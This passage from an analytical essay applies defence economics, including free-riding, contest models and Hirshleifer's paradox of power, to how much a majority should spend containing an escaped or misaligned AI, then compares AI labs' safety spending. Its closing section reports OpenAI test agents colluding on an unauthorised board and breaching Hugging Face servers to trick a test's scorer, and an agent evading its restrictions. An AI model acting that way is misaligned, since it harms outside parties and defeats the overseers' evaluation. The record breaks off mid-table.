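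Warp Speed's budget had reached roughly $18 billion by the end of 2020, less than 0.1 percent of American GDP. The programme could therefore succeed without moving millions of workers or converting whole industries. If a few specialised products can stop a threat and most of the research already exists, the lag may be closer to one year than to ten.

Even so, fewer than 3 million people had received a first dose by the end of 2020, far short of the 20 million officials had hoped to vaccinate. More than half a million Americans had died of COVID-19 by the end of March 2021, which shows that even a very fast build-up can come too late to prevent most of the early damage.

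### Patching software

Software defences avoid the factory problem because a vendor can send a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. The remaining delay comes from finding the flaw, writing the fix and getting people to install it.

Defenders can take too long just to install an available fix. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. On 12 May, 59 days later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using.

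Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI systems have found in other people's software, which gives one measure of the backlog of AI-found flaws. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed.

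Not all of the other 96 percent are dangerous vulnerabilities. Some reports may be recent, wrong or about minor flaws, and maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger. The count is therefore better evidence of a backlog than of the remaining danger.

If maintainers handle reports in order, the wait for a new one is

waiting time = reports in the queue ÷ reports handled per month

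Suppose maintainers receive 400 reports of software flaws a month and can handle 100. After a year the queue holds 3,600 reports, and a new one waits three years. Faster discovery makes this worse unless fixing speeds up too. Maintainers can shorten the wait for the most serious flaws by fixing those first, and AI tools can help write and test the fixes. Users still have to install the fixes, and attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw in computers that haven't installed it yet.

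## Allowing for free-riding on shared protection

A software fix protects everyone who installs it, including people who paid nothing towards finding the flaw. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good. National defence is the textbook example, since an army can't protect one house from invaders without also protecting the house next door. People who will be protected anyway have a reason to free-ride, leaving the cost to others. A majority of many separate defenders may therefore spend a much smaller share of its resources than any one of them would spend alone.

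The American economist Paul Samuelson published the standard test for how much of a public good a group should buy in 1954. It put into mathematics a theory that Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers had developed over the previous 75 years. The lecture *Public Goods and Private Goods* derives the test for two people, Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat and have to choose its size. Both of them enjoy all the space. Suppose another square metre costs $10 a month, and Cecil would give up $6 for it and Dorothy $7. They should take it, because it is worth $13 to them together, although neither would rent it alone. They should stop at the size where the two amounts add up to the cost. For n people, the condition is

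value of the next unit to person 1 + … + value of the next unit to person n = cost of the next unit

When people decide separately how much shared protection to buy, they buy too little. Each person buys another unit only if it is worth its full cost to them, and ignores its value to the others.

### Why large allies pay more than their proportion

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to NATO. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same enemy and pay the same price for defence. In an example with invented numbers, Big Atlantis has an income of 400, Little Atlantis has an income of 200, and a unit of defence costs 1. If the two countries have Q units between them, the next unit is worth 20/Q to Big Atlantis and 10/Q to Little Atlantis.

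Without an alliance, Big Atlantis would buy 20 units and Little Atlantis 10, each spending 5 percent of its income. If they bought the same amounts as allies, each would benefit from all 30 units. But the thirtieth unit is worth only 0.67 to Big Atlantis and 0.33 to Little Atlantis, less than it costs, so both would gain by cutting back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total falls to 20. Little Atlantis wants only 10 units and already has 20, so it buys none.

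| Arrangement | Big Atlantis pays | Little Atlantis pays | Defence each enjoys | Share of combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 20 | 10 | 20 and 10 | 5% |
| Alliance, separate decisions | 20 | 0 | 20 | 3.3% |
| Alliance, joint decision | 20 | 10 | 30 | 5% |

The joint decision follows Samuelson's condition, which sets the total at 30 but leaves open who pays. The table simply divides the cost in proportion to income.

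Little Atlantis pays nothing in this example because a country's spending on defence has no effect on how much it wants other things. Olson and Zeckhauser note that the result is less extreme in practice, because a country that gets free defence is in effect richer and may spend part of the gain on more defence. But the larger country still pays a disproportionate share. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice as many people as Little Atlantis, the two are otherwise identical, and Big Atlantis pays exactly twice as much. Both enjoy the same total defence, but the next unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it protects twice as many people there. That unit costs both countries the same, so either Big Atlantis wants to buy more or Little Atlantis wants to buy less.

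To test the model, they ranked 14 NATO members by their output in 1964 and by the share of it they spent on defence. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was statistically significant, and income per head did not explain it. The United States produced 60 percent of the members' combined output and paid 71 percent of their combined defence budgets.

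The correlation depends a lot on a few countries. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest defence share, and without it the correlation rises to 0.73. Leaving it out is reasonable, since Portugal was fighting to keep Angola as a colony, which had nothing to do with NATO's purpose. But the United States had the largest economy and the highest share, while Luxembourg had the smallest economy and the lowest share. Without those two, the correlation among the other 12 members is only 0.19. So there is good evidence that the United States paid more than its proportionate share, but much less evidence that size mattered among the other members.

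NATO's shared depots and pipelines provide a more informative comparison. The members negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay, so a small country that asked for another pipeline had to pay its percentage and couldn't leave the whole bill to a larger ally. In 1960 the United States had 63 percent of the members' total income and its military budget was 74 percent of their combined budgets, but it paid only 37 percent of the cost of shared facilities. Countries with larger incomes tended to contribute a smaller share of their income to these facilities (the correlation was −0.54), the reverse of the pattern for armed forces.

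Olson and Zeckhauser take this as support for their model, but they acknowledge another explanation. Smaller members had their own reasons to pay, because the facilities were in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the host country's property.

### Why a larger group may not try harder

In the Atlantis example, the threat stays the same whatever the allies do. Modeling an opponent who also chooses how hard to try requires a contest function, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning. In the simplest one, if the majority's total effort is X and the adversary's effort is Y, the majority's chance of winning is X/(X + Y).

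*Rent-seeking for pure public goods* (Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg, 1990) uses contests to study groups of different sizes that compete for a benefit all their members will share. To derive the central result, suppose the majority has n members who each value victory at v, while the adversary values it at V. Each unit of effort costs 1.

1. If a member adds a little effort, the chance of victory rises at the rate Y/(X + Y)². The member keeps adding effort until v × Y/(X + Y)² = 1.
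2. The adversary does the same, until V × X/(X + Y)² = 1.
3. Both expressions equal 1, so vY = VX, which gives X/Y = v/V.

The number of members, n, doesn't appear in the answer. Once total effort is high enough that no member's own gain from adding more is worth the resources, nobody adds more. Extra members only divide the same total among more people.

If the members decide jointly, they count everyone's gain, so the first step becomes nv × Y/(X + Y)² = 1 and the ratio becomes X/Y = nv/V. With 99 members who each value victory as much as the adversary does, the majority makes 99 times the adversary's effort if the members decide jointly and the same effort as the adversary if they decide separately.

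| 99 members, v = V = 1 | Majority's total effort | Adversary's effort | Majority's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Joint decision | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |

The majority's own effort is only about four times higher in the lower row. Most of the change in the ratio comes from the adversary, who sees little point in fighting a united majority and almost gives up. When members cooperate, each contributes only an additional 0.7 percent of what victory is worth to it, and the chance of winning nearly doubles.

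### What the contest result assumes

The fall from 99 to 1 depends on several assumptions, and one of the most important is that the cost of effort is linear. If the hundredth hour of work costs a member no more than the first, the total cost is the same whether one member does everything or all 99 do a little. Usually the first hours cost less. Suppose that an effort of x costs x²/2, so that each additional unit costs more than the last. Repeating the three steps with this cost gives X/Y = √(nv/V) when members decide separately. With 99 members and v = V, the majority makes about ten times the adversary's effort and wins 91 percent of the time. If the members decided jointly, the ratio of efforts would still be 99 to 1.

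Size therefore helps a majority somewhat even when nobody cooperates. *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* reports that economists who studied such purely public prizes concluded that a larger group wins at least as often as a smaller one. With linear costs and equal stakes, the two win equally often.

The result also assumes no limit on what anyone can spend. This matters when the stakes are much larger than the players' resources, as they would be if survival depended on the outcome. Suppose that each of the 99 members and the adversary owns 1 unit and values victory at 100. Without limits, the majority as a whole and the adversary would each spend 25, but the adversary has only 1, so it spends 1. By the first step, the members add effort until (X + 1)² = 100, so their total effort X is 9 and their chance of winning is 90 percent. A joint decision would raise the chance to 99 percent,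 but the members would spend almost everything they own. The adversary's limited resources can therefore make up for much of the majority's free-riding.

Unequal stakes also change the result. With linear costs, only the member who gains most from victory makes any effort, and everyone else free-rides. The ratio is then that member's v divided by V. If members value victory in proportion to their wealth, a majority with one very large member does much better than one with 99 equal members. The United States produces about 27 percent of world output, by SIPRI's figures. If governments held the 99 units in the same proportions, the United States acting alone would make about 26 times the adversary's effort. Concentrated wealth can therefore limit the harm free-riding does to a group, but everyone then depends on one member's judgement of the threat.

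Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, study contests in which some members of a group would be worse off if their group won. For example, when a region competes to host an airport, some residents want the jobs and others don't want the noise. Members can work for their group or sabotage it. There are two kinds of equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no one can gain by changing only their own behavior. In one, the only active member of each group is the one with the most to gain from winning. In the other, it is the one with the most to lose, who sabotages the group. A company that profits from a dangerous AI system might have a similar reason to obstruct its containment.

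### People cooperate more in experiments

Laboratory results are more encouraging. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), in *Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game*, had groups and individuals spend money in contests. Groups spent substantially more in total than individuals, although theory predicted that group size would make no difference. Both spent more than predicted, and groups spent even more when members could punish one another.

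*Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) reviews this and many similar experiments. In contests between groups of four, participants spent up to five times the predicted amount, with very little free-riding. By the formulas above, two such groups would spend four times the predicted amount if each group's members decided jointly, so the highest spenders spent more than they would have under full cooperation. Every experiment on group size in the review found that larger groups were more likely to win, even when the theory predicted otherwise.

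It isn't clear why people try so hard. They may enjoy winning, misjudge the odds, care about their teammates or identify with the group. Individuals competing alone also overspend, by a median of 72 percent across 30 experiments, so not all of the extra effort comes from cooperation.

Governments and companies may behave differently from four students in a laboratory, because they decide through budgets, over years, and have to justify the cost to voters or shareholders. The experiments are good evidence that the equation X/Y = v/V is too pessimistic about small groups of people, but weaker evidence about how a hundred governments would share the cost of defending against a slow and disputed threat.

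### Weakest links and best shots

So far we have assumed that protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied two other cases. Under the weakest-link rule, protection depends on the smallest effort, as with a sea wall that holds back water only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, it depends on the largest effort, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and one success is enough.

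Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer security. Each user or administrator chooses how much effort to make and pays for it, while all of them benefit if the system works. Suppose ten firms share a system, and a working system is worth 10 to each of them. A unit of effort costs 1, and an effort of x keeps the system working with probability 1 − e^(−x). A firm acting alone would choose 2.3 units, which gives 90 percent reliability.

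If efforts add up, the ten firms together still provide only 2.3 units. They should provide 4.6 units once everyone's benefit is counted, which would give 99 percent protection. The best-shot rule leads to the same outcome, because only one firm makes an effort under both rules.

Under the weakest-link rule, a firm gains nothing by doing more than the others, but it can't free-ride either, since any cut in its own effort lowers the protection it gets. All ten firms can settle on 2.3 units each, which is also the best joint choice because another unit of protection now requires ten units of effort. Varian proves that identical firms deciding separately can reach the ideal level, however many there are. They can also settle below it, because a firm that expects the others to do nothing has no reason to make an effort itself.

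The main danger under this rule is a member who values the system less than the others do. If one of the ten firms values it at only 2, that firm chooses 0.69 units and reliability falls to 50 percent for everyone. The other nine can't fix this by working harder, so they would do better to pay that firm to improve. Moving up to 2.2 units would cost the firm about 1.5, while the others would gain about 21 in total after paying for their own extra effort.

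Adding members can therefore strengthen or weaken protection, depending on how their efforts combine. If the members differ, a larger group is likely to include both someone with an unusually strong reason to act, which helps when efforts add up, and someone with an unusually weak one, which hurts when protection depends on the smallest effort.

Glenn Harrison and Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these ideas with participants who chose in turn. Theory predicted the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and the experiments strongly confirmed this.

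Most real defences mix the rules, but one of them usually dominates:

| Rule | Whose effort decides the outcome | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Everyone's together | Troops on a shared front, shells for an ally, searching many networks for intruders |
| Weakest link | The least careful member's | Quarantine, guarding copies of a secret, refusing to host an escaped AI system |
| Best shot | The most successful member's | Vaccine research, writing a software fix, inventing a way to detect misaligned AI |

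A single threat can require all three. One company can write a software fix that protects every user, so writing it follows the best-shot rule. Installing the fix mostly protects the user who installs it, except on a shared network, where one unpatched computer may let an attacker in. A single laboratory's method for detecting misaligned AI might also serve everyone. But if an escaped system needs only one careless host, more spending by the most cautious hosts won't stop it from finding one. The total share of resources spent on security is a poor guide to weakest-link defences because it doesn't show how the spending is distributed.

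How efforts combine also affects which laws would help. Varian finds that when efforts add up, whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply should face a fine equal to other people's losses, so that they take those losses into account. For a weakest-link system, courts should instead set a standard of care and hold anyone who falls below it liable.

Varian adds an attacker to a version of the model in which success depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender has a lower cost of effort relative to its stake than the attacker does, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it away. If the defender's relative cost is higher, it has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. Free-riding could move a group of defenders from the first situation to the second. Suppose three defenders each have a stake of 5, the attacker has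 a stake of 10, and all have equal costs. The attacker gives up if the defenders act as one, because their combined stake is 15, but keeps attacking if they act separately, because each then has a smaller stake than the attacker.

### What keeps free-riding in check

Taxes solve much of the problem inside a state, because the government decides how much each citizen gives the army and makes everyone pay. The n in the contest formula should therefore count independent decision-makers, such as governments and large companies, rather than individual people. For the same reason, Olson and Zeckhauser suggest that NATO's smaller members might form a union, which could require each of them to contribute to their common interest. No government can tax the whole world, though, and funding for pandemic preparedness fell about a third short.

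Free-riding may also weaken when survival is at stake. A country in an all-out war might add an ally's help to its own defence effort without reducing that effort. Olson and Zeckhauser cite Britain in the Second World War, and Mark Harrison's figures support them. Britain's military share of output was as high in 1944 as in 1941, although the American share had nearly quadrupled. Britain is only one case, and it was being bombed by Germany, but it suggests that free-riding holds down the ordinary security share more than the peak share.

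Members also get private benefits from their own forces. An army can put down a revolt, guard against a neighbour inside the alliance, or defend the part of the border that matters most to the country paying for the army. Later economists built this into the theory by letting the same spending produce both shared and private benefits. Because of these private benefits, some distrust among allies can make an alliance's forces larger, as Olson and Zeckhauser had already noticed.

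Private benefits seem to explain NATO's recent spending better than size does. In SIPRI's 2025 figures for Poland, Denmark, the United States, Sweden, Germany, France and Canada, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the military burden is about −0.36, the opposite of the 1964 pattern. Seven countries are too few to test this properly, and three of them were included because their spending had risen quickly. Even so, a country close to Russia can clearly have a high military burden despite a small economy. An AI system that could attack anywhere through a network would not give any member this special reason to pay.

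The effect of political pressure is harder to judge. Olson and Zeckhauser expected appeals to fairness to fail, because small members were already acting in their own interest. They also expected a large ally's threats to be weak, because the large ally would suffer badly if it withdrew its own contribution and had little to gain from a small ally's. Yet Canada and NATO's European members raised their combined defense spending as a share of GDP by more than half after agreeing to the 2 percent target in 2014.

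Russia's attacks on Ukraine explain part of that rise, since they gave European governments their own reasons to spend more. Pressure probably explains some of it too. ICDS found that 12 governments stopped just above the target, and so many would have had no reason to stop there if they had responded only to the danger. Some may have reached the target partly by reclassifying existing spending, so the bunching is better evidence that they cared about the target than that they bought more defence.

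NATO also gives a rough idea of how much to adjust for free-riding. In 1964 the other 13 members in Olson and Zeckhauser's table spent 5.6 percent of their combined output on defence, or 62 percent of the American rate. In 2025 Canada and the European members spent 2.3 percent, about three quarters of the American rate. These gaps may overstate free-riding, because the United States also pays for forces in Asia and elsewhere that have little to do with NATO. They may understate it if the United States ignores the benefits to its allies and so spends less than it otherwise would. For an alliance with one dominant member, a treaty and decades of practice, reducing the share by a quarter to two fifths is a reasonable starting point. A loose group of equal members, with no treaty or history of cooperation, could need a much larger reduction.

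## Working out how large a share would be enough

Even if free-riding lowers the share of resources that defenders mobilize, that share may still be enough against a small adversary. To find out, one can start with how much a large side would choose to spend against a small one, given its other uses for those resources. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have more reason to fight and so devote a larger fraction of their resources to it.

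### The paradox of power

In Hirshleifer's model, each side has resources R and splits them between production and fighting effort F. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and a contest function divides it. In the simplest version,

side 1's income = F₁/(F₁ + F₂) × (R₁ + R₂ − F₁ − F₂)

Fighting harder gives a side a larger slice of a smaller pool. Side 1 should stop when one more unit of effort costs it as much through the smaller pool as it gains through the larger slice, which happens at

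best F₁ = √(F₂(R₁ + R₂)) − F₂

The same formula holds for side 2 with the labels swapped.

Suppose the large side has 99 units and the small side has 1. If the small side commits its whole unit, the large side's best effort is √(1 × 100) − 1 = 9 units, or about 9 percent of its resources. That wins it 90 percent of the remaining 90 units, which is 81. With 8 or 10 units of effort it would get about 80.9. The small side does commit everything, because its best response to 9 units would be 21 and it has only 1.

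The small side ends up with 9 units, nine times its starting amount. The large side could easily fight harder, but each unit it moves into fighting comes out of a pool that is already nine tenths its own. The small side gives up almost nothing by fighting, because it would get none of the pool otherwise.

If ρ is the adversary's fraction of all resources, the large side's best share is

√ρ ÷ (1 + √ρ)

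and the small side takes √ρ of the output. An adversary with 0.1 percent of resources therefore calls for a share of about 3 percent. Cutting the adversary to a tenth of its size cuts the large side's best share only to about a third.

These formulas apply while the smaller side has less than a quarter of the total. Above a quarter, each side puts a quarter of the combined resources into fighting and they end up equal, even if one started with 70 units and the other with 30. When they start equal, each spends half of what it has on fighting, which *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) also derives.

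The results depend on how decisive a lead in effort is. Hirshleifer models this by raising each side's effort to a power m, so side 1's slice becomes F₁^m/(F₁^m + F₂^m). With m = 2, for example, each side's effort is squared. The table gives the large side's best choice of effort when it has 99 units and the small side commits its only unit.

| m | Share the large side commits | Output the large side wins | What the small side ends up with |
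|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 76% | 20.9 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 90% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 5.7% | 97% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 99% | 0.8 |

In the last row the small side loses ground, which matches Hirshleifer's finding that the richer side gains on the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough. When the sides are equal, greater decisiveness raises each side's best share from a half at m = 1 to four fifths at m = 4, because falling slightly behind does more harm.

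### How far to trust the 9 percent

The 9 percent figure doesn't depend much on what the two sides are fighting over. In the lecture *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, two nations compete for an outside prize of fixed value. If the prize is worth 100 units and the poorer nation has 1 unit, the richer nation's best effort is again 9 units.

In *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025) also change the model, so that the attacker can seize the defender's output but its own output is safe. With equal costs, an attacker with less than about 31 percent of the defender's resources still puts everything into fighting, and a defender with 99 units facing an attacker with 1 again puts 9 into defense. Chowdhury and Topolyan compare such an attacker to small terrorist groups that only fight, whereas a larger group such as Colombia's FARC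 also ran businesses and collected taxes.

The war in Ukraine allows a rough check of these models. Russia's GDP is about 12 times Ukraine's. At that ratio, Hirshleifer's model with m = 1 predicts that Ukraine commits all of its resources and Russia 22 percent. Chowdhury and Topolyan's version, with Russia as the attacker and equal costs, predicts 28 percent for Ukraine and 2.6 percent for Russia. The actual military burdens in 2025 were between the two predictions, at 40 percent for Ukraine and 7.5 percent for Russia. Both models correctly predict that the smaller side commits a much larger share, but their predictions are too far apart to establish how large that share will be.

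The small side may also have the advantage of giving up less when it arms. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) describes a contest between two sides with equal resources, one of which is more productive. The less productive side arms more and takes the larger part of the total, because it gives up less output for each unit of resources it puts into weapons. The paper gives the example of knights and lords, who generally consumed more than the peasants they ruled.

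A more serious doubt is whether the contest function should make success depend on the ratio of efforts. If it does, a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes even a tiny one. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) argues that this fits only idealised conditions, such as a uniform battlefield and full information. Where there are refuges, or the winner tires or gets distracted, success may depend instead on the difference between the two efforts.

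A side can then give up and still keep something. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a player that values the prize at 400 spends about 66, while a player that values it at 100 spends nothing and keeps 7 percent. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, found that this kind of contest can end in peace, submission, insurgency or war. When the outcome depends on the difference in effort, a single unit of effort changes it little, so a ratio model probably exaggerates what a very small adversary can gain from open fighting.

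### When defeat is permanent

All the calculations with 99 units treat the contest as a fight over one period's output, in which the large side can reasonably accept losing a tenth. But a contest function can also give the chance that one side wins everything, and a 10 percent chance of losing everything for good is much worse than losing 10 percent of one period's output.

In the fixed-prize version, the prize can be made larger. If it is worth V, the large side's optimal effort against 1 unit is √V − 1. The next table measures V in years of the two sides' combined output, which is 100 units a year.

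| Value of winning | Share the large side commits | Chance that it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year of output | 9% | 10% |
| 10 years | 31% | 3% |
| 25 years | 49% | 2% |
| 100 years | 100% | 1% |

A defender that would lose its whole future should therefore spend several times the 9 percent. The square root keeps the increase moderate, because each extra unit of effort removes less of the remaining risk. The last row should not be taken literally, because a society must keep its people alive while it fights.

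Damage can also become permanent even if no single battle is decisive. Suppose the two sides play Hirshleifer's original game repeatedly, and each side's income becomes its resources for the next round. The small side starts with 1 percent of resources and has 10 percent after one round, 32 percent after two and half after three. In each round, the large side maximizes its income for that round and ignores how much stronger its opponent will be in the next.

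Mehlum and Moene's *Fighting against the odds* studies contests in which the winner gains an advantage in the next fight, for instance by taking control of the army. This raises the value of winning today, so fighting can become more intense as the two sides grow more unequal, whereas standard one-period models predict the opposite. Skaperdas and Vaidya add that such compounding rewards can lead to open war even when neither side is mistaken about the other's strength.

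A defender can also spend less if laws, courts or treaties keep part of its income secure from seizure. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model of two equal sides, arming is proportional to the insecure part. When a large side faces a small one, its arming falls less than proportionally. If only 25 of the 100 units are open to seizure, the fixed-prize formula gives a best effort of √25 − 1 = 4 instead of 9. But legal protection helps only against an adversary that the law can restrain.

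### Laboratory tests

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 participants. Pairs of players divided their endowments between production and fighting. According to Klaus Abbink's survey *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, the 12 treatments varied how unequal the endowments were, whether m was 1 or 4, and whether players kept the same partner.

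The paradox mostly appeared where the theory predicted it and not elsewhere, and people fought harder when m was high. They generally fought a little less than predicted, especially with a fixed partner, which suggests some pairs were learning to cooperate. Even so, their choices were much closer to the selfish prediction than to the cooperative one.

The main exception is that most poorer players didn't commit everything when, in theory, they should have. Abbink notes that any mistake in this situation can only lower the effort, since nobody can commit more than everything. A small adversary that behaved like these students would be somewhat easier to contain than the model implies, but a defender would be unwise to rely on that.

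Abbink also describes an experiment by Carter and Anderton in which only one player's output could be seized. The defender chose its fortifications first, and the attacker then chose how much to attack. When attacks were ineffective enough, theory predicted that the defender would deter them completely. More than half of the choices matched the theory exactly, and attackers chose their best response 86 percent of the time.

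If deterrence works, a defender needs only enough protection to make attacking a poor use of the adversary's resources. But the attackers in this experiment could earn money by producing instead of attacking. An adversary that has no peaceful alternative, or doesn't value one, gives up nothing by attacking, so the defender has to be able to defeat it.

### The break-even share

As m rises, a small lead in effort matters more. In the limit, the side with more effective force always wins, as in the Lanchester equations that military analysts use to model combat. The question is then simply whether the defender's useful effort is at least as large as the adversary's effort requires. The security share at which the two are equal is the break-even share:

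s* = k·r/(c·A)

Here r is the adversary's resources, all of which it commits, A is the defender's resources, c is the fraction of the defender's effort that is useful, and k is the amount of defence needed for each unit of attack. With r = 1, A = 99, c = 0.5 and k = 1, the share needed, s*, is 1/49.5, or about 2 percent. This is an average over the whole majority, so if half of its members free-ride, the others have to commit twice as much.

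Two percent is slightly less than the 2.5 percent of GDP that the world already spends on its armed forces. But unless the larger effort always wins, reaching the break-even share gives the defender only an even chance. To win with 90 percent probability under Hirshleifer's ratio function, the defender needs 9 times the break-even effort if m = 1, 3 times if m = 2 and 1.7 times if m = 4.

| m | Share for an even chance | Share for a 90% chance | Share for a 99% chance |
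|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% | Impossible |
| 2 | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 3.5% | 6% |

The defender can't reach the entry for 99 percent at m = 1 because it would take twice the resources the defender has. An estimator who isn't sure how decisive the contest is should therefore treat s* as a minimum.

### What delay costs

The adversary may grow before the defence starts. Each time its resources double, so does the break-even share:

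s* after a delay = s* now × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

With the same values of c and k, the results are as follows.

| Doublings before the defence starts | Adversary's resources | s* if A stays at 99 | s* if the adversary takes its gains from the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 8 | 16% | 17% |
| 4 | 16 | 32% | 38% |
| 5 | 32 | 65% | 94% |
| 6 | 64 | More than 100% | More than 100% |

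Three doublings raise effort from a peacetime level to that of a serious war. After five doublings, even with A unchanged, the break-even share is above the 40 to 55 percent that seems to be the ceiling for a defender relying on its own resources. The last column is worse for the defender because theft is both a gain for the adversary and a loss for the defender.

The table assumes that the defence starts all at once, but real defenders build up gradually while the adversary keeps growing. Suppose a defender raises its share of resources spent on security from 2.5 to 45 percent at the pace of American munitions output in the Second World War, and half of its effort is useful throughout. The adversary has 1 unit at the first official response and doubles every year. The defender starts slightly ahead, falls behind at about month 7 and catches up at about month 22. It then has more than two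 years to win before the adversary outgrows what the defender can field at its peak share.

If the adversary doubles every six months, the defender falls behind after about three months and never catches up. After 28 months, the defender commits 12 percent of its resources but needs to commit 51 percent. A higher peak share would hardly help, because the adversary is too far ahead to catch long before the defender reaches its peak. Starting earlier or building up faster would help more.

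### When defence costs more than attack

Increasing k has a similar effect to a delay. If each unit of attack requires ten units of defence, the break-even share rises from 2 to 20 percent, as it would after about 3.3 doublings.

A k of 10 is possible when the defender has to protect many places and the attacker needs to take only one. Chowdhury and Topolyan cite several models in which an attacker wins this way, by taking a single battlefield. If there are ten sites and the attacker can see the defences before choosing where to strike, the defender has to match the attacker's full strength at every site, so k is 10. It would be lower if the attacker had to commit first or if the defender could move its forces in time. It can even be below 1 where walls or secrecy favour the defender.

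The best share in Hirshleifer's model depends less strongly on k. If m is 1 and all the large side's effort is useful, making each unit of the adversary's effort count tenfold raises the large side's best share from 9 to 23 percent and lowers the share of output it wins from 90 to 70 percent. When protection takes a lot of resources, the large side does better by accepting some of the loss than by preventing it all. That is sensible if the loss is a slice of one year's output, but not if it is a 30 percent chance of permanent defeat. The break-even share is the better guide when defeat would be permanent, because it doesn't let the defender risk its survival for more output.

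Halving k, doubling c or starting one doubling time earlier halves the break-even share, and the opposite changes each double it. With k = 10, the break-even share is 40 percent after one doubling, 81 percent after two and 162 percent after three. After three doublings, committing all its resources would not be enough unless the defender also found a way to defend itself with fewer resources.

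## Checking the estimate against what AI developers have spent on safety

A few AI developers have already had to contain systems that acted against their wishes, so we can compare these calculations with real spending. The comparison is rough because developers disclose only partial figures for their safety spending, each as a share of a different total.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would put 20 percent of the compute it had already secured into the problem. That sounds like twice the 10% of IT spending that firms put into cybersecurity.

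But OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total if the company kept buying chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who says nobody told the team how the 20 percent would be spread over the four years, whether as 20 percent in each year, 5 percent in each year, or some other schedule. The table shows how much this matters if OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled them every year, a growth rate chosen only for illustration.

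| Year | Total compute | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if it gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Even the generous reading ends at 2.5 percent, the same as the world's military burden.

Half a dozen people told Kahn anonymously that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it.

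According to Tech Brew's summary, the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported in *The New Yorker* that the team got around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. They discuss their investigation in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Kahn's article also uses the words "1% or 2%", but to describe a schedule that would have been compatible with the pledge, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year, rather than to report what the team received.

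The 1 to 2 percent figure is probably too low for OpenAI's whole safety effort, because the company described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models. The figure may still overstate what the team could do, since old chips do less work per hour.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in *Science* for companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. That is less than a third of a company's compute, because developers also use a lot of compute to serve customers. If research took half of the compute, safety would get a sixth of the total, still eight times the upper figure for the Superalignment team.

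### The attack on Hugging Face

Those shares are for a developer that isn't facing an emergency. OpenAI faced one in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and the researchers concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded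 four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report on the incident. The last column shows the number of days until the company recognised that its own agents were involved.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days to recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to get around its restrictions | 73 |
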